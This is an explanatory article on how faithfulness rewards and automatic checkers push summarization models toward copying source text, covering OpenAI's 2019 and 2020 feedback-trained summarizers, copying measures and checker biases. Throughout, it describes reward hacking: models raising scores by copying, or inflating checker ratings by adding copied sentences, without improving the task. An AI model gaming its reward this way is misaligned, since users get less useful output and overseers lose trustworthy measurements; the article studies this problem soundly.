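# How rewards for faithfulness to a source teach AI models to copy

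## What faithfulness rewards measure and why copying scores well

A faithfulness reward is a training signal that rises as an AI model's output agrees more with its source, the text, image or code that the output is supposed to follow. An output is faithful if it adds nothing to the source and contradicts nothing in it. Developers use these rewards to reduce how much models make up. A summary, for example, should contain only what the article contains, and an answer drawn from documents should not go beyond them. But the surest way to agree with a source is to repeat it, so these rewards can also train a model to copy.

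Suppose the source reads, "The harbor bridge closed to trucks on May 3 after engineers found cracks in two supports. Cars may still use it." Here are three possible summaries.

- A copied sentence: "The harbor bridge closed to trucks on May 3 after engineers found cracks in two supports."
- A correct paraphrase: "Cracks in two supports have kept heavy vehicles off the harbor bridge since early May."
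- A paraphrase with an error: "Cracks in two supports have kept all vehicles off the harbor bridge since early May."

The last two differ by one word, which makes one of them false. Real systems make this kind of mistake. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) describe a summarizer that was given a news story about the death of a woman born on March 5, 1898, and produced the sentence "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898."

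To catch such errors automatically, developers use a checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a given sentence. The checker described in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) returns the probability that the source supports the sentence, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability reaches a threshold, such as one half. Suppose the checker returns 0.99, 0.90 and 0.15 for the three summaries above. These numbers are invented, but the order is the one to expect. The copy scores highest because the checker has nothing to infer. For the correct paraphrase, it has to connect trucks with heavy vehicles and May 3 with early May, and each connection adds a little uncertainty.

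If each sentence is scored only pass or fail, a copy and a correct paraphrase score the same. Over many sentences, copying still scores higher because paraphrasing sometimes introduces errors. Suppose a model's paraphrases pass 90% of the time and its copies pass 99% of the time. With one point per pass, ten paraphrased sentences would score 9 on average and ten copied ones 9.9. The model could close that gap by paraphrasing more accurately, but it's easier to paraphrase less. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that any method that makes summarizers copy more, intentionally or not, would make them more faithful.

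### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The points are the reward, and the thermostat's rule for choosing what to do is the policy.

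A language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training samples answers, scores them and changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people or from a checker. The 2026 paper *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, for example, uses a reward of +1 for each sentence of a model's reasoning that a checker finds faithful to the context, and −1 for each sentence that fails.

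Developers rarely let the optimizer chase the reward without restraint. They usually add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the model that training started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

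where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known result about this objective. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

In other words, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of every output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

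If the reward for the bridge summaries is the checker's probability and $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the copy against the correct paraphrase by $\exp(0.09/0.05)$, or about six, even though both sentences are true. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 cuts that factor to 1.2, but it also cuts the factor favoring the correct paraphrase over the false one from about three million to 4.5. The penalty depends on how far the model moves, regardless of direction, so it limits both copying and the correction of errors.

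Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The original method used people's preferences, but a developer can also let a checker pick the better-supported answer in each pair. If those answers tend to contain more copied text, the model will also learn to copy.

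Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition, a stricter one, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Under their definition, the proxy reward used in training and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1, and a robot that cleans only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0. The true value of the first robot's work is 1, and that of the second is 2.

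A support score can go wrong the same way. Suppose one model answers every question by reciting loosely related sentences from the documents, while another answers directly but occasionally gets a fact wrong. The first model gets the higher support score, though most people asking the questions would probably prefer the second.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. A reward reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so quite different behaviors can receive the same score, and optimization favors whichever is easier to produce. They connect this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The pass-or-fail version of the bridge example is a small example of this compression, since a copied sentence and a correct paraphrase both earn a 1.

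### Likeness, support and the reference answer

"Faithfulness score" can refer to quite different calculations, and what copying earns depends on which one a developer has chosen.

Some scores measure how closely the output resembles the source, using shared words for text and visual similarity for reference images (pictures supplied to show what a person or object looks like). An exact copy gets the maximum score because no other output could be closer to the source. These scores also fail to detect some errors. The two bridge paraphrases have exactly the same words in common with the source, so a word-overlap score cannot distinguish the true one from the false one.

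A checker estimates whether the input supports the output. New wording is allowed, so a perfect checker would give a correct paraphrase a full score. A pure copy also scores close to the maximum, and Pham and colleagues say its support holds "almost by construction." The method in *FEQA* shows why. It turns a summary sentence into questions, has a second model answer them from the source, and compares the answers with the summary. When the summary sentence is a copy, the source contains the exact sentence the questions came from.

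High support does not make a copied sentence useful, though. "Cars may still use it" passes any reasonable check against the bridge story, but a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell what "it" is. In practice, a score meant to measure support can also reward likeness to the source. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, warned that model-based scores that need no reference answer may rely on word overlap.

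Measuring an output's likeness to a reference answer adds a third text, a correct example that the model does not see. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that most word-overlap scores are of this type. A pure copy of the source earns credit only for what the source and the reference have in common, which varies a great deal.

In Newsroom, a large collection of news articles with human-written summaries, the average article has 659 words and the average summary has 27. A system that returns a whole article of that length may include every word of the summary, but at most 27 of the 659 words it returns, about 4 percent, can match. Returning only the opening sentence could do much better, especially if the person who wrote the summary borrowed from it. By contrast, if the task is to fix one misspelled word in a 500-word letter, returning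 the letter unchanged matches the target on 499 words but leaves the error in place.

A reference answer discourages copying only to the extent that the right answer differs from the source. Running a copy baseline, a trivial system that returns all or part of the source unchanged, measures how high a score copying gets on a given metric.

### Measuring copying: coverage and density

Summarization researchers call an output extractive if it consists of the source's words and abstractive if it puts the content into new ones. Most outputs fall in between. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two measures of how extractive a summary is and used them to sort 1.3 million news summaries.

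Both measures begin by finding the copied fragments. The procedure moves through the output from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the source, marks that run as a fragment and continues after it. A single shared word counts as a fragment of length one, and a word with no match counts as new. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

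where $|A|$ is the number of words in the output and $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment. Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in copied fragments. Density squares the lengths, so long fragments carry more weight. It amounts to giving each word the length of the fragment it sits in, or zero if the word is new, and taking the average.

Suppose 16 words of a 20-word answer are copied from its source, in one fragment of 12 words and another of 4. The answer's coverage is (12 + 4)/20 = 0.8 and its density is (12² + 4²)/20 = 8. Another 20-word answer shares 16 scattered single words with its source, perhaps only because both use the vocabulary of the subject. Its coverage is also 0.8, but its density is only 16/20 = 0.8.

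For the bridge summaries, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the measures come out as follows.

| Output | Coverage | Density | Checker's probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0.99 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase with an error | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

Neither coverage nor density measures whether a sentence is true. The false sentence about the world's oldest person has a coverage of 1.0 because it consists entirely of a six-word fragment and a four-word fragment from its source. The summarizer introduced the error by joining them. The sentence's density is 5.2, compared with 10 for an unbroken copy of the same length, which shows only that the fragments were joined.

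Comparisons of density also need to account for length, because longer outputs can reach higher values: an unbroken copy of $n$ words has a density of $n$. Coverage counts even single-word matches such as "the" and "in," so some researchers ignore short matches. Pham and colleagues count only runs of at least five words, which would lower the first 20-word answer's coverage from 0.8 to 0.6 and the second's to zero. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in such runs, and authored otherwise. All these measures match strings, so copied text will look original if the model swaps in a synonym every few words.

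### Copying and memorization

Copying means reproducing material from the model's input, while memorization means storing training data in the model so that it can be reproduced even when it is not in the input. The two can produce identical text. If someone pastes in a famous speech, asks for a summary and gets back the speech's opening line word for word, the line could have come from the pasted text, from training, or from both.

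*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies where a model's words come from by running the model on each question twice, once with the supporting text and once without. It counts words that appear in the supporting text as knowledge from the context, and uses the words the model is likely to produce without that text as a proxy for knowledge stored in the model.

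A document can conflict with what the model learned in training. If the two give different dates, a faithful answer uses the document's date, even if that date is wrong.

Lambert makes a related distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized model has become better at earning the reward, even on new examples, but the reward was not quite the right goal. Copying under a faithfulness reward is a case of over-optimization, because a model that has learned to copy can also copy from documents it never saw in training.

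### When copying is the right output

Copying counts as reward hacking only if the user wanted something else, and often the user wants the source's exact words. Changing one word of a quotation makes it a misquotation. In a contract or a statute, replacing "shall" with "may" can turn a duty into an option. A dose of 0.5 milligrams in a medicine leaflet has to be copied exactly.

Long and colleagues argue for copying, with medicine as their main example. They say that patients, and clinicians dealing with a rare disease, may not know enough to notice when a paraphrase departs from its source. Anyone can also check a copied passage by searching for it in the original. Pham and colleagues, who set out to reduce copying, agree that ordinary faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim quotation where an application calls for it.

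The case for copying is weaker when the user asks for a simpler explanation or an answer that combines several documents, because there may be no suitable sentence to copy. Even where copying is right, it protects only against errors that the model would have introduced. If the leaflet misprints the dose, the copy will repeat the misprint and still score well on support.

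## OpenAI's 2019 summarizers that learned to copy

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarize by rewarding them for summaries that people liked. The researchers asked people to pick useful and accurate summaries and used no automatic faithfulness score. The models learned to copy whole sentences, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called them "smart copiers" in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

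OpenAI's 2019 model was tiny by today's standards, but the case is unusually well documented. The researchers published their instructions to labelers, measured the copying, and tried again a year later with better labeling.

### How the training worked

The researchers started with GPT-2, a language model that predicts how a text continues. Their version had 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used two datasets. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read," pairs Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights that the sites published alongside them.

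For each text, the model wrote four summaries, and a labeler from the company Scale AI chose the best. Offering four at once made better use of the time the labeler had spent reading the text. The choices then trained a reward model, a second network that gives each summary $y$ of a text $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. According to the reward model, the chance that a labeler picks summary $b$ from the four is

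$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as likely as possible. The reward model therefore learns whatever the labelers tend to choose, whether or not the researchers intended it.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. It wrote two million summaries, the reward model scored them, and a KL penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from the original GPT-2, with $\beta$ set to 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. The penalty kept the text readable. When the researchers left it out of a related experiment on cheerful story continuations, the model produced strings of repeated words. Copied sentences are already readable, and the penalty did not prevent copying.

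As the model changed, it began to write summaries unlike those the reward model had learned from. The researchers therefore kept sending new summaries to the labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The main models used 60,000 labels each.

OpenAI instructed labelers to look for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. Labelers were told to mark a summary down if it included information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article. The instructions did not list copying as a fault.

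This feedback-only model was not trained on the human-written reference summaries. For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised model to imitate those summaries, and a combined model that started from the supervised one and then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

### Accurate copies and inaccurate paraphrases

The feedback-only model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, although it had no special copying mechanism built in. The table combines accuracy counts from Ziegler and colleagues with copying rates derived from OpenAI's own account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

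| Model | Sentences copied whole: TL;DR | Sentences copied whole: news | Accurate summaries: TL;DR | Accurate summaries: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Feedback-only | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Combined | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |

The researchers judged accuracy themselves and admitted some unease about publishing their own labels. Thirty texts per dataset is a small sample, but the gaps between the feedback-only and combined models are so wide that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or merging several sentences into a false one.

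In one randomly chosen example, a fan of the singer Emma Blackery had written a long post about her music. The post opened with a remark about why it was on Reddit. The feedback-only model skipped the remark and copied the next four sentences almost word for word. It dropped the word "complicated" from the second, so a count of exactly repeated sentences would not include that sentence.

The model consistently skipped greetings such as "hey" in TL;DR posts and short labels followed by a colon in news articles. Its summaries began with the first three words of the text 28.3% of the time on TL;DR and 77.6% of the time on news, but only 0.2% and 1.4% of the time when the text started with one of these openings. The original GPT-2 also skipped them, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward had taught the model where to copy from.

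To compare two systems, the researchers had three labelers judge the summaries of each of 1,024 texts and took the majority choice. The labelers preferred the feedback-only model to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred it to the combined model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text and needs no training, did better still. Labelers preferred it to the feedback-only model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles, even though training that model had used 60,000 labels and two million practice summaries.

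Lead-3 also did well on ROUGE, a standard score that measures word overlap with the reference summaries. On news, its average ROUGE score was 31.6, compared with 31.1 for the supervised model, 28.7 for the feedback-only model and 32.8 for the best published system at the time. News stories usually start with the main facts, so their opening sentences make a strong summary.

### Why labelers chose copied summaries

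Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations, one of which is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 occasionally copied before it received any feedback, and those summaries were accurate. Labelers who followed the instructions would have chosen them, and training then made copying more common.

This fits the accuracy counts and gives labelers a good reason to prefer the feedback-only model to the combined one, which misstated something in 19 of 30 Reddit summaries. But it doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to the human-written references. OpenAI reported that its researchers found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

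The other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. Finding a copied sentence in the article is easier than checking that a paraphrase matches the article's meaning, so a labeler in a hurry could follow the rule OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." That would explain why the references lost to the feedback-only model and also to lead-3, which won on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

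The researchers' method of collecting labels made such a habit hard to catch. Training needed new labels within about 30 minutes, so some of a careless labeler's choices could shape the reward model before quality checks exposed the problem.

The evidence for the shortcut is indirect, since nobody recorded how the labelers reached their decisions. In a later check on TL;DR, two labelers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. A labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, while random choices would agree 25% of the time. A criterion that the labelers shared and the researchers did not would explain this pattern. But the difference between 46% and 38% is weak evidence because the margins of error are large, and the check used summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences.

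A shortcut also can't explain why lead-3 beat the feedback-only model on news. Nearly every sentence from that model was copied too, so both would have passed the same quick test. Some reference summaries were also poor. The Emma Blackery fan's own summary of the post was "Emma music gud yes very love magic," and a careful reader might well prefer four copied sentences to that.

The combined model is hard to explain on either account. It too learned from labelers' choices, yet feedback raised its copying only from 3% to 6% on TL;DR and from 16% to 30% on news. A lower starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because on news the supervised model copied twice as often as the original GPT-2, yet after feedback it copied less than a third as often as the feedback-only model. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the difference.

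### What changed in 2020

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed both the labeling and the training in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). OpenAI said the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries its researchers considered average. This time it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The contractors went through paid training, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and received regular feedback on their choices.

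The labelers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, and only then compared two summaries. This step exposes copied sentences that make no sense by themselves, like "Cars may still use it" in the bridge example. Labelers were told to give the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. Summaries were also supposed to be short and to the point, but the published excerpt of the instructions contains no instruction to penalize copying.

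Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, slightly more than the 73% on which researchers agreed with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because there were two options instead of four, so random choices would agree half the time.

In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) pointed out that paying labelers per summary puts them under time pressure. They proposed that labelers first practice on tricky examples, including summaries that merely copy, and get feedback after each one. They also proposed making "condensation" an explicit criterion, so that labelers would judge how well a summary compresses its source as well as how much it includes.

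Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected labels in large batches, which left more time for quality control. Reinforcement learning started from a supervised model, as it had for the combined model in 2019, and the KL penalty now applied to drift from that model. They trained only on Reddit posts, partly because simple copying already did so well on CNN/Daily Mail. They kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

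Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time. Part of this preference was due to length, since labelers tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write close to the maximum length. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two systems and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. At equal lengths, the estimated preference fell to about 65%.

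"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) measured copying by finding the longest series of word pairs that appeared in the same order in the summary and the post, then dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. Unlike the 2019 count, this measure detects partly copied sentences.

| Model, tested on TL;DR | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
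| Before summarization training | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| Supervised | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Human feedback slightly reduced copying in the larger model and increased it in the smaller one. The same difference appeared when the researchers tested these models on news articles. One possible reason is that the larger model paraphrased more accurately and so had less to gain from copying, but the researchers did not test this.

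The researchers also checked whether people preferred the more heavily copied of two summaries by the same model. For the smaller supervised model, labelers preferred it 58% of the time and the researchers themselves 62%, so haste among labelers can't be the whole reason for the preference. For the larger feedback-trained model, labelers preferred it 53% of the time, close to chance.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better labeling, because Stiennon and colleagues did not test the new labeling separately. Starting from a supervised model might account for much of the change, since the combined model of 2019 copied only 6% of its TL;DR sentences whole, even with the old labelers.

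In a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, a commenter called nostalgebraist objected that the final evaluation seemed to use the same labelers whose choices had trained the model. A model trained on people's preferences will naturally do well when the same people judge it. The researchers agreed with the labelers 73% of the time on the main evaluations, which only partly answers the objection.

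However, the basic method has also worked outside OpenAI. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the scaling behavior that Stiennon and colleagues reported on the TL;DR dataset.

### A second look at the shortcut

The new labelers still preferred lead-3 to the references on news. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length.

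Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these comparisons for labeler mistakes. In 20 of them, lead-3 had won by three points or more. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out a key point, often because the news site had written its highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 reference summaries contained information that was not in the article, so it looked invented to a labeler. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. This weakens the shortcut explanation for news, since careful readers had good reasons to make the same choice.

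On Reddit posts, however, the trained labelers in the 2020 study rated simple copying poorly. In one post, the writer complained about a boyfriend who was neglecting his studies and their relationship for a video game. The writer used the first two sentences to greet Reddit and say that the couple's year together had been great. As a summary, those sentences received 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage of the important points and 2 overall, while the human-written reference received 7 overall. In 2019, labelers had chosen the opening sentences over the reference on 97% of Reddit posts. The reversal suggests that many of the 2019 labelers had been judging carelessly, though the 2020 study had also removed very short references, which were usually of low quality.

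Some people like extractive summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with those of Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's summaries were highly extractive and the writers' were much more abstractive, but readers liked the two equally overall. One reader who wrote abstractive summaries preferred the model's summaries.

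More recent work has found a different weakness in human labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four widely used test sets, then compared these judgments with the single label people had given each summary. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. On two test sets, the human labels matched the average of the sentence judgments better than they matched this strict rule, for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with a heavy workload may go by an overall impression instead of checking every sentence.

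That habit would reduce the advantage of copying. If errors are independent, at the earlier rates of 90% for paraphrased sentences and 99% for copied ones, a three-sentence paraphrase passes the strict rule 73% of the time and a three-sentence copy 97%. If labelers accept any summary with at least two correct sentences, the paraphrase passes 97% of the time and the copy almost always. A model therefore gains more by copying when the judge is stricter. Pham and colleagues found in 2026 that copying also raises the reward when the judge is an automatic checker.

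## Faithfulness scores for summaries and the share of copied words

Collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic scores that check a summary against its source. These scores tend to be higher for summaries that copy a larger share of their words from the source. This may be because copied summaries contain fewer errors, or because the scores are too low for correct paraphrases. Evidence supports both explanations. The difference matters for training because a reward that penalizes correct paraphrases teaches a model to copy even when copying doesn't improve accuracy.

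### Entailment and question-answering scores

An entailment score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the summary follows from the source. Some versions, such as SummaC, compare individual sentences instead of whole texts. This favors copied sentences, which always have an exact match in the source, over sentences that combine information from more than one source sentence. In the bridge example, "Cars can still cross the harbor bridge, but trucks have had to stay off since May 3" is correct, but neither source sentence supports all of it.

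FEQA, the question-answering score by Durmus and colleagues, forms each question by hiding a name or noun phrase in the summary. The score depends on how well the answer found in the source matches the hidden phrase, measured, for example, by how many words they share.

Suppose FEQA hides "heavy vehicles" in the correct paraphrase of the bridge story. The question might be "What have cracks in two supports kept off the harbor bridge?", and the answer found in the source might be "trucks." "Heavy vehicles" and "trucks" have no words in common, so a word-overlap measure gives the paraphrase no credit, while a summary that copied "trucks" would get full credit.

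Even so, FEQA handled paraphrase better than other scores of its time. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with very abstractive one-sentence summaries, it was the only score in the comparison that correlated with people's judgments of faithfulness. Scores based on word overlap or entailment matched those judgments much less closely on XSum than on more extractive summaries.

### Comparing systems that copy equally often

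To study the link between copying and faithfulness, Ladhak and colleagues trained several versions of BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, to write a headline from a news article's first sentence. The articles came from Gigaword, a collection of about 4 million. Versions with higher coverage, the share of a headline's words that lie in copied fragments, tended to get higher scores from three automatic checkers. People also judged their headlines faithful more often, so the checkers' scores reflected a real difference in faithfulness.

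A new method can score higher than an old one because it paraphrases more accurately or merely because it copies more, which makes progress hard to measure. Ladhak and colleagues therefore proposed measuring "effective faithfulness" by comparing a system with an ordinary model that copies equally often.

They sorted the training examples into four groups of similar size by the coverage of the human-written headline, then trained a control model on each group without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. Each control wrote headlines for 200 articles, and three people judged whether each headline was faithful. The faithfulness score is the percentage of "faithful" judgments. Plotting the four scores against coverage gives a curve. Any other system's score can then be compared with the curve at that system's coverage.

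| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.25 | 71.83 | | |
| Control 2 | 60.57 | 79.50 | | |
| Control 3 | 73.64 | 86.67 | | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.94 | 89.17 | | |
| Baseline, trained on all the data | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
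| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

The values between the controls come from straight-line interpolation. Loss Truncation, for example, has a coverage between those of controls 3 and 4, so the curve's value is

$$86.67 + \frac{79.55 - 73.64}{86.94 - 73.64}\,(89.17 - 86.67) \approx 87.8$$

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. The DAE method trains only on the words of each headline that a checker, also called DAE, marks as supported. Loss Truncation beats the baseline by 3.8 points and the DAE method beats it by 3.0, but neither reaches the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying more.

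The Gigaword figures don't quite support that conclusion. Moving along the curve from the baseline's coverage to Loss Truncation's would add only 0.6 points to the faithfulness score, and moving to DAE's would add 0.4. The baseline started well below the curve, and the two methods closed most of that gap. A safer conclusion is that neither method did better than training on a well-chosen quarter of the data. Control 3 copied less than the baseline and was more faithful. The differences in score are also small for a sample of 200 headlines, where the margin of error on a score near 87 is roughly three to five points.

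For each article, Ladhak and colleagues' own system, the selector, picks the most abstractive of the four controls' headlines that pass a checker. The researchers first retrained the checker on people's judgments. The selector copied much less than the baseline and was slightly more faithful. Its lead over the curve could be due to chance, but five other settings of the selector were also above the curve, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. All of them chose from the same headlines, however.

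When the researchers used people's judgments instead of the checker to choose among the four headlines, faithfulness reached 98.00 at a coverage of only 63.55. For nearly every article, therefore, at least one control had written a faithful headline, and identifying that headline was harder than producing it.

### Paraphrasing does introduce errors

The four controls learned from different examples, which might have differed in more than how much they copied. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this problem by changing how much a single trained model copied. As the model wrote, they multiplied the probability of each possible output by a discount for every fragment it had copied:

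$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

Here $|f|$ is the length of the fragment and $h$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $h = 2$, a copied two-word fragment halves the output's probability, and a four-word fragment divides it by 16. Using the inverse of the discount encourages copying instead.

Dreyer and colleagues also built a measure of abstractiveness that runs from 0 to 100%. It counts copied sequences of up to four words. It also finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, even with gaps, so swapping in an occasional synonym does not make copied text look original.

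The table shows results for BART trained on CNN/Daily Mail news articles. People judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. The density figures, which give more weight to long copied fragments, come from the full test set.

| Setting | Abstractiveness | Density | Judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying encouraged | 9.7% | 28.9 | 94.8% |
| No change | 17.6% | 15.4 | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty ($h = 4$) | 43.5% | 4.6 | 87.0% |
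| Strong penalty ($h = 2$) | 70.8% | 2.2 | 76.7% |

The same model made more errors when it copied less, so at least part of the link between copying and faithfulness is real. Even a perfectly accurate checker would have given this model more reward for copying.

But the mild penalty cut density by 70% and lowered factuality by only 4.2 points. In a separate comparison of informativeness and coherence, people preferred the summaries produced with the mild penalty to those produced without it.

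Models also differ in how accurately they paraphrase. At 50% abstractiveness, Dreyer and colleagues estimated a factuality of 84.4% for the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail but only 56.7% for BART trained on XSum. The training data probably explains the difference. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, so the summary often contains facts that the source lacks. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details that aren't in the source.

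Comparing systems without accounting for copying can therefore be misleading. An older system built to copy words from its source had a factuality of 92.5% on CNN/Daily Mail, slightly above BART's 91.2%, but its abstractiveness was only 5.5%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest averaging the two measures, giving factuality twice the weight. BART then scores higher, 66.4 to 63.5, although the choice of weights is partly subjective.

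More recent evidence suggests that skilled writers can reword a source heavily and stay accurate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People rated the human summaries as more faithful and more informative, even though they used a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely. However, the study did not measure the share of copied words.

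### Lower scores for correct paraphrases

Testing a checker for bias against paraphrase requires comparing copied and reworded claims that are equally correct. Godbole and Jia (2025) made this comparison in *Verify with Caution* for five checkers: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, a family of smaller models built to check claims against documents. They used 11 datasets in which people had labeled each claim as supported or unsupported, and sorted the claims by the share of each claim's word pairs that also appeared in the source.

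All five checkers rejected supported claims more often when the claims had little overlap with the source, and accepted unsupported claims more often when they had a lot. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the source. Both kinds of mistake favor copying, because the checkers are less likely to wrongly reject a correct copy and more likely to miss a small error inside copied text.

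The result depends on the human labels, which are less reliable for paraphrases. For one summarizer, Durmus and colleagues found that human agreement about faithfulness was 95% on CNN/Daily Mail and only 70% on the more abstractive XSum. Some of the paraphrases that Godbole and Jia's checkers rejected may have contained errors that people missed.

Godbole and Jia also found a problem with checkers that read long documents in pieces. They gave one MiniCheck model the same documents both whole and split into 500-word pieces. Sometimes no single piece contained all the word pairs that a claim shared with the document. For such claims, splitting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. A sentence copied from one place in the document usually avoids this problem.

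Adding copied text can also raise a score without correcting anything. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, took summaries with known errors and added a random sentence from the source to each. Four of the six scores they tested rose sharply, in many cases by at least as much as when someone corrected the error. One likely reason is averaging. If one of a summary's two sentences is wrong, adding a correct sentence raises the share of correct ones from half to two-thirds.

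One of the two exceptions was a prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to rate the summary directly. Its ratings responded to real corrections and changed little with harmless rewording, but the model tended to rely on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake when the source was accurate.

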